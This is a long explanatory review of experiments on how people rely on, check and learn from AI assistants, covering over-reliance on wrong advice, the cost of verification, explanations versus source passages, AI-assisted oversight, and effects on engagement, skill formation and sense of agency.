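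Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. With these payments, people asked for advice less often, and the accuracy of those with AI improved, from 7% to 14% in the experiment that displayed advice automatically. People with AI also declined somewhat more often in two of the three experiments, but still far less than people without AI. In the experiment with advice on request and a reminder of the payments before every question, people with AI declined 8% of questions and got 16% right. These averages imply a loss of about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without AI, who declined 41%.

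The main limitation is that the advice was almost always wrong. This rules out the explanation that people were sensibly following a good adviser, but it also means the experiments can't show how well people distinguish good advice from bad. Participants didn't know the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. If their experience with chatbots was mostly good, following the advice may have been a reasonable policy that failed on six unusual questions. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

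### Correcting an AI's suggestions

An experiment that mixes right and wrong suggestions is closer to ordinary office work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 2,784 participants. They saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly from an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when this takes extra effort or when they have a favourable attitude to AI.

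Half the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the other participants did, so they accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was therefore no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the other group, and a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics found no difference. The extra work increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, and measuring accuracy alone would have missed both changes.

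People with favourable views of AI and automation accepted more errors and were less accurate. This was a correlation, because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half the participants filled in the attitude survey. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

Making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong had no clear effect on how people treated the rest. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants also had no clear effect, unlike the payments in the film experiments. The bonus may have seemed out of reach, or the task may have been too hard for extra effort to help much. People could do better in the film experiments just by ignoring the AI, but here they had to understand the table.

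How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. A letter that applies the 30-day rule to a faulty kettle contains this last kind of error.

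## When people check what the assistant produced

In the emissions experiment, people accepted more errors when rejecting a figure meant extra work. Checking is extra work too, and since most output is right, most checks find nothing. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose that a wrongly refused refund costs the shop an hour of staff time to put right. With some invented but plausible figures, the support worker's options look like this:

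| Check | Chance of an error | Chance of finding it | Average saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at a suggested sentence | 1% | 90% | 32 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Skim a full draft | 5% | 30% | 54 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Compare a full draft with the order and the refund rules | 5% | 90% | 2 minutes 42 seconds | 3 minutes |

The glance at the sentence and the skim are both clearly worthwhile. The thorough check isn't worthwhile, because it takes two and a half minutes longer than the skim and saves only 1.8 minutes more. On these figures, a worker who skims is behaving sensibly, even though 3.5% of the letters will go out with a wrong refusal.

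Much of the time a full draft saves comes from not having to look up the order and the rule, but a worker who checks the draft thoroughly has to look them up anyway.

Whether the thorough check is worthwhile also depends on whose losses count. If a wrong refusal loses the shop the equivalent of 100 minutes in custom and staff time, the check is worthwhile for the shop. But when a manager counts replies per hour, time spent checking counts against the worker, while the shop and the customer bear most of the loss from a wrong refusal. The worker may therefore skip checks that the shop would want.

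Checking becomes less worthwhile as assistants improve. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, skimming a draft takes 30 seconds and saves 11 on average. Someone who stops reading at that point may just have noticed that reading takes more time than it saves, even if they look complacent.

### How errors add up

A longer text is more likely to contain a mistake. If an assistant makes 20 independent claims and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is about 67% (0.98^20), so about one text in three contains a mistake. At the same accuracy per claim, a refund letter with five claims would be entirely right about 90% of the time, and a report with 100 claims only 13% of the time. For 98% of the 20-claim texts to be free of errors, each claim would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

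Whether errors are independent matters a lot here, and real errors tend to cluster. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right in four tries at each, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best averaged 85.8%. If the answers were independent and each 97% likely to be right, the figure would have been about 61%.

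Errors tend to cluster, so more texts are entirely correct than multiplying the chances that each part is correct would suggest. Clustering also makes asking the assistant again a weak check, because a model that gets a question wrong once is fairly likely to get it wrong again.

These figures aren't error rates for ordinary office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. Individuals who answered one question from each group also made mistakes, getting 90.8% right even though the researchers had already dropped the questions that more than one person in four missed. A person who checks an assistant's work by redoing it will therefore sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

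### Do people weigh the costs?

Early experiments found that showing people an AI's explanation did not make them less likely to accept its mistakes. Some researchers concluded that over-reliance comes from mental shortcuts that people can hardly avoid. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected instead that the explanations had been too much work to check.

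Across five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Following a line through a maze of that size is much quicker than solving it. Other people got the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to trace, and they did no better than people with no explanation. In the easiest version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers.

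People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so that a mistake lost them more money. The payments in the film experiments had a similar effect, but the bonus for the top 10% in the emissions experiment did not.

People seem to respond to how much effort checking takes and how much they gain from it, at least when they know both. These participants had practised with the AI, received feedback after each maze, and seen it fail on about one in five. A new user of an assistant has little idea how often it is wrong. The explanations also made mistakes unusually easy to spot, because each one left a visible hole in a wall. A language model can justify a wrong refund rule in a paragraph that shows no visible sign of the mistake.

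### Programmers' checks

*Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an early study of GitHub Copilot, found that programmers spent 22.4% of their time checking the tool's suggestions and 14% writing new code. Copilot suggests code as the programmer types. Mozannar and colleagues recorded 21 programmers, then had them watch the recordings and label what they had been doing.

Programmers often postpone checking. In 61 cases they accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, sometimes because Copilot offered code one line at a time and a single line was hard to judge when it relied on code not yet written. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Postponing the check also makes it easy to underestimate the time spent on a suggestion. The programmers spent an average of 3.3 seconds on each of these suggestions before accepting it, but 15.2 seconds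 in total once later checks were included.

Nobody in the study worked without Copilot, so the study can't show whether the tool saved more time than the checking took. *When to Show a Suggestion* (2023), also by Mozannar and colleagues, proposes that the tool withhold a suggestion if checking and editing it would take longer than writing the code by hand. This rule is hard to apply because the tool has to predict those times before the programmer sees the suggestion.

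AI agents now write much longer stretches of code, and programmers can spend a lot of time on checks that are unlikely to find the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work could contain defects that cause no error message. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

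A support worker could check the customer's name, the order date and the spelling in a letter that applies the wrong rule. The worker would spend time on these checks and feel reassured by them, but they could not catch that mistake.

### Clinicians' checks

A wrong dose in a discharge letter can do far more harm than a wrongly refused refund, so clinicians have a stronger reason to check. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. These users said they checked an average of 70% of the output line by line. Nearly two-thirds of them had found an error that could have affected a patient if it had gone into the record.

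Users who trusted the tools more checked less of the output, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less also find fewer errors that would lower their trust. The sample is small, and the percentages are the users' own estimates, which may well overstate how much they checked.

Reviewing a draft can work very well. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was at the appointment can compare the note with what they remember. Omissions, like the 60-day rule missing from the summary, are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note.

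Unneeded drafts still take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never received a reply. They used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings in real-world pilots. Clinicians in these pilots edited nearly all drafts before sending them, though this doesn't prove that they caught the errors.

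*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

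These radiologists were reading the images themselves, but the wrong suggestion seems to have changed how they interpreted them. The figures show that a professional can examine the source and still miss the mistake, though they don't predict how often this happens in a clinic, because the rate of planted errors was high and the product was fake.

### Sources, passages and explanations

An assistant can make checking easier by giving people something to check its answers against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three such aids in an experiment with 162 members of the public. Participants saw 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and judged whether each was correct. The answers gave details such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another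 saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 41% |

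The last two columns are approximate. They follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates, given that 30% of the answers were wrong.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and people with explanations were fastest. But they accepted about 18 out of 30 wrong answers, compared with 8 for people with the article and 6 for people with the passages. They made up for this in overall accuracy by hardly ever rejecting a right answer. For most purposes, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because a wrongly rejected answer usually just gets a second look, while a wrongly accepted one ends up in the finished work.

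People with explanations also felt no less sure of their judgements, with average confidence at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group. The explanations raised trust in the AI that had produced the answers, but participants trusted the explanations themselves no more than other groups trusted the article or the passages.

Irons and colleagues relate this to the stages of automation. Finding passages automates the gathering of information and leaves the judgement to the user, while giving an argument for an answer partly automates the judgement. This distinction is close to the boundary Wickens and colleagues proposed between informing people and choosing for them, and the experiment is better evidence for that boundary than the two small studies they had.

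The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. But they had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, and it only sometimes objected to a wrong one. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm.

That is also why explanations helped in the mazes, where the highlighted path made wrong answers easier to reject, but hurt here, where the written justification mainly made them easier to accept.

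For short facts such as a location, people were about equally accurate with explanations, passages or the whole article. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary has to cover. At the refund desk, the order date and both refund rules would probably be enough to check the decision, but not a summary of the customer's whole history.

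### When an AI helps with the check

If a person cannot check everything, another AI could help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI was being deceptive or whether a planned action was safe. They took the most common answer among three people as the human verdict. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short rationale.

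People were about as accurate overall with Sonnet's help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%). With help, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on the questions that Sonnet got right when tested by itself, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions it got wrong.

The two effects nearly cancel because Sonnet was right more often than it was wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, it answered about 653 correctly and 347 incorrectly. With its help, people got about 48 more answers right on the first group and about 56 fewer on the second, a net loss of eight answers, or 0.8 percentage points.

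Only those 56 answers matter for someone whose job is to check Sonnet, because a checker adds nothing by agreeing with the model when it is right. A checker whose overall score is steady may therefore have become much less useful.

Seeing alternatives didn't protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer, people who picked from a list that included the right one rarely chose it. On questions about deception, they chose it 11% of the time, even though the display didn't show which answer Sonnet preferred.

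A similar effect appeared when Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The design was meant to direct people's effort to the uncertain parts, but on one set of questions Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people were again mostly reviewing its answers.

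Shi and colleagues can't show that the help caused these changes, because it isn't clear from their records whether they assigned people to the conditions at random. They also scored people against the answers the model gave when working alone, which sometimes differed from the advice people saw. Still, people's accuracy where the model was wrong fell by a similar amount with two models and two kinds of help. The result was in the same direction in the experiment with explanations, where people were randomly assigned.

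On 12.7% of the questions, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with Sonnet's 65.3%. Nobody knows how to make that choice reliably. Shi and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to use the human answer, across 260 combinations of data and confidence measures. On average, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse than always using the human or the AI, whichever was more accurate overall.

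They suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict. This worked better in earlier research by Jain and colleagues, and it resembles the passages in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. Another option is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. In that study, people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

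A shop could also have a second AI, instead of a person, check the first. Suppose 5% of letters are wrong. If the second AI misses one error in ten, for reasons unrelated to what caused the original mistakes, 0.5% of letters go out wrong. If both models tend to misread the same rule and the second misses half of the errors, 2.5% go out wrong. Such overlap is likely. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and models.

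AI checkers can also over-rely on the information they are given. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code using notes, some of them false, from an analysis program. False assurances that a missing safeguard was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to search for the safeguard. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Checking each note separately against the code and showing the model which notes had failed raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been due to chance.

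## Mental effort, engagement and learning

A support worker who properly checks a draft reply about a faulty kettle has to think about the fault and the refund rules. Sending the draft unchecked saves that effort, and saving effort is a large part of the reason for having an assistant. But new workers learn the rules by thinking through cases, and they need to know the rules to check later drafts.

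Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention. Engagement is how actively the person thinks about the content of the task. Someone can use a tool constantly with little engagement. For example, a worker might approve 200 letters a day without reading them.

### Relief or disengagement

Researchers usually divide cognitive load by where it comes from:

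- Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. The difference between unwanted and faulty goods takes some effort to grasp, whoever explains it.
- Extraneous load comes from the tool or from the way the task is set up, such as having to search three databases for one order date.
- Germane load is the effort that builds understanding. A new worker who puzzles out why a leak counts as a fault will probably remember it next time.

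A screen that shows the order date beside both refund rules removes extraneous load, so the worker can give more attention to the decision. A full draft removes that load too, but it also removes the germane load of making the decision. In both cases, the worker would probably say the job had become easier. The lost effort matters less for someone who has applied the rules for ten years, because they have little left to learn from another refund decision.

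Education researchers working on computer tutors for classrooms first described the "assistance dilemma", the problem of how much help to give a learner. Learners may find a task too hard without enough help, but they may not learn to do it independently if they get too much.

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. It suits control rooms, where designers worry about overloading the operator, but it doesn't separate useful effort from wasted effort. Tests measure what people understood or remembered, but not how hard they worked to learn it. Researchers can also record the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The recordings can show that activity differs between two groups, but not what anyone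 was thinking about.

### Three degrees of help with lecture notes

Note-taking makes people process a lecture as they decide what to write down, and it gives them a record for later. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Xinyue Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested both benefits with 30 students who had said they found note-taking difficult. Each student watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes, with a different kind of AI help for each. The software offered a transcript, a short summary of each sentence or two, or structured notes on the preceding minute or two. Students could drag any of this into their notes or ignore it.

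After each video they took a short test without their notes, then revised their answers with the notes in front of them.

| AI help | Score without notes | Score after revising with notes | Overall mental effort, 1 to 9 | Inserted AI passages that students edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 11.9 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 26% |
| Short summaries | 13.9 | 15.3 | 4.5 | 40% |
| Structured notes | 10.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 8% |

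Students did best with the summaries, the middle degree of help. When tested without notes, they scored 3.6 points higher with the summaries than with the structured notes (p < 0.001), a little more than one standard deviation, and 2.0 points higher than with the transcript (p = 0.034). The evidence that they scored higher with the transcript than with the structured notes is weaker. That difference averaged about 1.6 points, and the reported p-value of 0.044 comes from an estimate for the first video alone.

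Revising raised the scores of students with structured notes by 1.8 points, slightly more than with the other kinds of help. But even with their notes open, these students scored lower than students with summaries had scored from memory.

Students' ratings of overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the three kinds of help (p = 0.20), and neither did their ratings of engagement. The transcript took the most effort to read, which is extraneous load. Students agreed more strongly that reading the AI's notes had improved their understanding when the notes were structured than when they were a transcript, although they learned least from the structured notes. Their editing is better evidence of disengagement than these ratings. They changed 40% of the summaries they inserted but only 8% of the passages from the structured notes, and one student admitted to "zoning out".

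Chen and colleagues conclude that students preferred the structured notes because they were easy to use. But while students enjoyed the notes more than the transcript and were keener to use them again, they did not rate them significantly above the summaries. So the experiment doesn't clearly show that people prefer the notes, which helped students learn least, to the summaries, which helped them learn most.

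Timing may explain part of the result. A new summary appeared about every 15 seconds, while the lecturer's point was still fresh, but the structured notes arrived in large blocks after the lecturer had moved on. Fully written notes might do less harm if they arrived in small pieces. The experiment also had no condition without AI, so it can't show whether even the summaries were better than ordinary note-taking.

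### A copilot and an agent

More automation looks much better in *Code with Me or for Me?* (Valerie Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which programmers used both GitHub Copilot and an agent called OpenHands. A copilot here suggests code and answers questions, while the programmer runs the code and fixes what goes wrong. The agent can do all of this itself. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with each tool on realistic tasks, such as fixing a bug in widely used software.

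With Copilot, 25% of participants solved their task correctly, compared with 60% with the agent (p = 0.02). Correct solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of the user's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent (p = 0.01). The time comparison uses only about five Copilot solutions and 12 agent solutions. It also excludes the time the agent worked alone, which would raise the agent's average to 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore saved time only for users who had something else to do while they waited.

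With the agent, participants reported lower cognitive load (p = 0.0006), and more of them said they could do things they couldn't do before. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, though the overall difference in understanding was not significant (p = 0.07). One participant said of Copilot, "it's the bad code and errors that helps me understand the changes". Participants were more inclined to keep using Copilot than to switch to the agent (p = 0.04), even though they had solved more with the agent.

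The results of the two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. The note-taking experiment tested what students knew afterwards, while the programming experiment tested whether the code worked, without requiring anyone to explain it or change it unaided. If the students with structured notes had been marked on the notes, they might well have come first. At the refund desk, a manager who counts correct letters would choose the agent, but a manager who wants staff to be able to handle a case without it would also have to test the staff.

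The success rates are out of date because the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in spring 2025, and METR's time horizon has grown many times over since then. A current agent would probably solve many more of these tasks. It would also produce more code per request for the user to understand, so there is no obvious reason to think that understanding the code has become easier.

### Working code that its owner can't explain

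*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured both the finished work and how well people understood it. 54 computer science students built a web game, a variation on noughts and crosses in which each player takes two turns in a row. Half of them had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program or adapt the snippets themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code while seeing only a few extracts of it.

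The agent group finished faster and with more accurate code, but understood the code less well. The difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002), which is conventionally considered large. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did not do much better at this, despite starting from better code, and did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version.

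Students who knew more about web programming handed in more accurate code when they used the chatbot, but not when they used the agent. In both groups, the more knowledgeable students understood their code better. A teacher or employer who sees only the finished program may therefore be unable to tell who understands it.

How students used the agent also seems to matter. The seven who approved its changes one file at a time answered an average of 78% of the comprehension questions correctly. The six who let changes through by typing their next request averaged 62%. The first group also knew more to begin with, so reviewing may not explain the whole difference. Even that group scored below the chatbot group's average.

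Students recognised that the agent had left them with a weaker understanding, but still preferred it. One asked what the point was of learning something that AI could build for them. That is a fair question about a game that nobody will ever need to change, but understanding matters more when someone has to find out why a program charged a customer twice.

### What knowledge workers say about their own thinking

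In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made six kinds of thinking, such as analysis and evaluation, take more or less effort.

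Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Overall, they said thinking took less effort with AI than without it. People who were more confident that AI could do the task were less likely to report thinking critically about it, while people who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to.

According to Lee and colleagues, the workers' effort moved from doing the task to overseeing it. For example, they spent less effort finding information and more verifying it. A teacher who had generated a picture for a lesson on hand washing still thought about its content. The teacher noticed that it had no soap dispensers, worked out what it needed to show, and asked for a new one.

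The survey can't show that AI reduced critical thinking, because there is no baseline for the 59%. Nobody knows how often these people would have thought critically about the same tasks without AI. The workers also had to compare the effort of a task they remembered with that of one they mostly hadn't done. When they reported less effort, they could have meant that the AI had spared them tedious work or that they had stopped thinking. The students with structured notes show how poorly people can judge what helps them understand.

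The link with confidence is a correlation too. Confidence in AI might make people think less, but people may also be confident in AI on the routine tasks that need little thought. Microsoft Research notes that people may review output less critically when they think the stakes are low and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. That could be a sensible use of effort if people judge the stakes correctly.

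### Brain recordings of essay writers

Brain recordings avoid the problems of self-report but have other limitations. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the best-known study of this kind, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third no tools. Each person stayed in the same group for three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

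Kosmyna and colleagues found that connectivity, a statistical measure of how activity at one electrode relates to activity at another, was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from the essays they had just written and felt less ownership of them. When they later wrote without ChatGPT, their connectivity was still reduced in two frequency bands. The researchers called the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt". *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that software researchers now also use the term for teams that gradually lose their shared understanding of a system.

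The study attracted a great deal of attention, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, give the most detailed criticism:

- A study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.
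- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and did not make clear how they had corrected for running so many.
- They counted connections that were stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of these does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.
- The fourth session reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity with the topic may have affected the results.

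Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity need not mean less engagement, since it could also come from shifts in attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. The pattern was also not entirely consistent, because ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than search users in some frequency bands.

The quoting result is easier to interpret than the recordings. Search users could quote their essays about as well as people without tools, and only the ChatGPT group did worse. Search automates gathering information but leaves the writing to the person, while ChatGPT can do both. People may remember sentences better when they have composed them, as the generation effect predicts. The quoting result doesn't show that ChatGPT users understood their topic less well, because someone can understand an argument without being able to quote it.

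### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested understanding directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library none of them had used, and let half of them use an AI assistant that could write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

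According to Anthropic, the programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01) and was largest on questions about finding errors. AI did not save a significant amount of time (an average of about 23 minutes with it and 25 without, p = 0.39), because some people spent many minutes writing questions to it.

Shen and Tamkin suspect that the group without AI learned more because it encountered more errors. The typical programmer in that group hit three errors and had to solve them, compared with one in the AI group. Several of the errors came from misunderstanding concepts that the quiz later tested.

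They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
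| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score, which suggests that thinking about the code mattered more than typing it.

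These groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The comparison between having AI and not having it is sounder because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to those conditions. But it covers about an hour of work, and the quiz came straight afterwards. They expect an agent to be worse for learning than their chat assistant because an agent requires even less participation, but they did not test one.

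### When AI improves learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Roughly half could use any AI tool they liked. All the students then took a test without AI, and about a week later they returned for another test and another essay.

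Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, or 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.021). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Their second essays, written without AI, were also better. Some of the first gain may not be real learning, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during that test. Excluding students who admitted doing so cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

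AI led the students to spend less time writing and more time reading and searching. Those who used it mostly asked it to explain things. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the tool and only 9% as having it do the work for them, while most of the rest did both. The few who had it do the work handed in better essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later.

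This result may differ from Shen and Tamkin's because the participants had different goals. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays. They also gave both groups the same amount of time, so students could use any time they saved on writing to read. Support workers who save time usually have to use it to serve the next customer.

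Contractor and Reyes's result is consistent with 14 other experiments they reviewed, in which AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those experiments used AI adapted for teaching, for instance to give hints instead of answers, so the average may not apply to an assistant built to get work done.

### Skill over months and years

An hour-long laboratory session is too short to show the effects of using an assistant every day. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests and practice, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except for those who had reached the rosters of two elite contests. These elite programmers may use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. They may also differ in talent or motivation, which a study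 of existing records cannot rule out.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a shorter experiment in which people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of those who did may have been struggling anyway.

Companies' enormous records of how people use AI can't settle whether those people are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records mostly show people using skills they already have, while learning shows up only when people later work without help. A log of 200 approved letters would look the same whether the worker was learning the refund rules or forgetting them.

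The few studies that have tested how workers perform without help after using an assistant have mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which senior patent lawyers worked better unaided after using a drafting assistant but junior ones did not, and another in which adults with less education kept some of their gains. They also cite evidence consistent with learning among customer-support workers, whose assistant suggested replies but left them to deal with the customer.

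## Sense of agency and ownership of the result

If a support worker answers a complaint by hand, nobody has to ask who answered it. With an assistant the question gets harder, partly because people can mean several things by it:

- The feeling of agency is the immediate experience of causing something. It stays in the background, and people mostly notice it when it fails, as when they press a light switch and nothing happens.
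- The judgement of agency is the conclusion someone comes to afterwards, when they think about who or what caused the outcome.
- Actual control is how far the person's actions could have changed the outcome, whatever the person feels about it.
- Ownership is the person's view that the finished product is theirs.

Psychologists use "sense of agency" for both the feeling and the judgement of being in control, and neither has to match how much control a person has. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, mention gamblers who place higher bets when they start the bet themselves, although this doesn't change the odds. The approval button at the refund desk could have the opposite effect. It gives the worker a lot of control, because they can stop a wrong refusal by not pressing it, but they may feel that they had little to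 do with the letter.

### Measuring the feeling of agency

Researchers can measure the judgement of agency by asking people to rate how far they caused something. This doesn't work for the feeling, because people who answer the question have already started to reflect. The usual substitute is a test of time perception:

1. The participant presses a key at a moment of their choosing.
2. After a delay of, say, 500 milliseconds, a tone sounds.
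3. The participant estimates the delay.
4. The researchers subtract the real delay from the estimate. An estimate of 420 milliseconds gives an error of −80.
5. They compare this error with the errors people make when they did not cause the tone on purpose, for example because their finger moved involuntarily.

People tend to judge the delay between a key press and its effect to be shorter when they meant to press the key. Haggard and colleagues reported this in 2002 and called it intentional binding, because the action and its effect seem to move closer together in time. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency.

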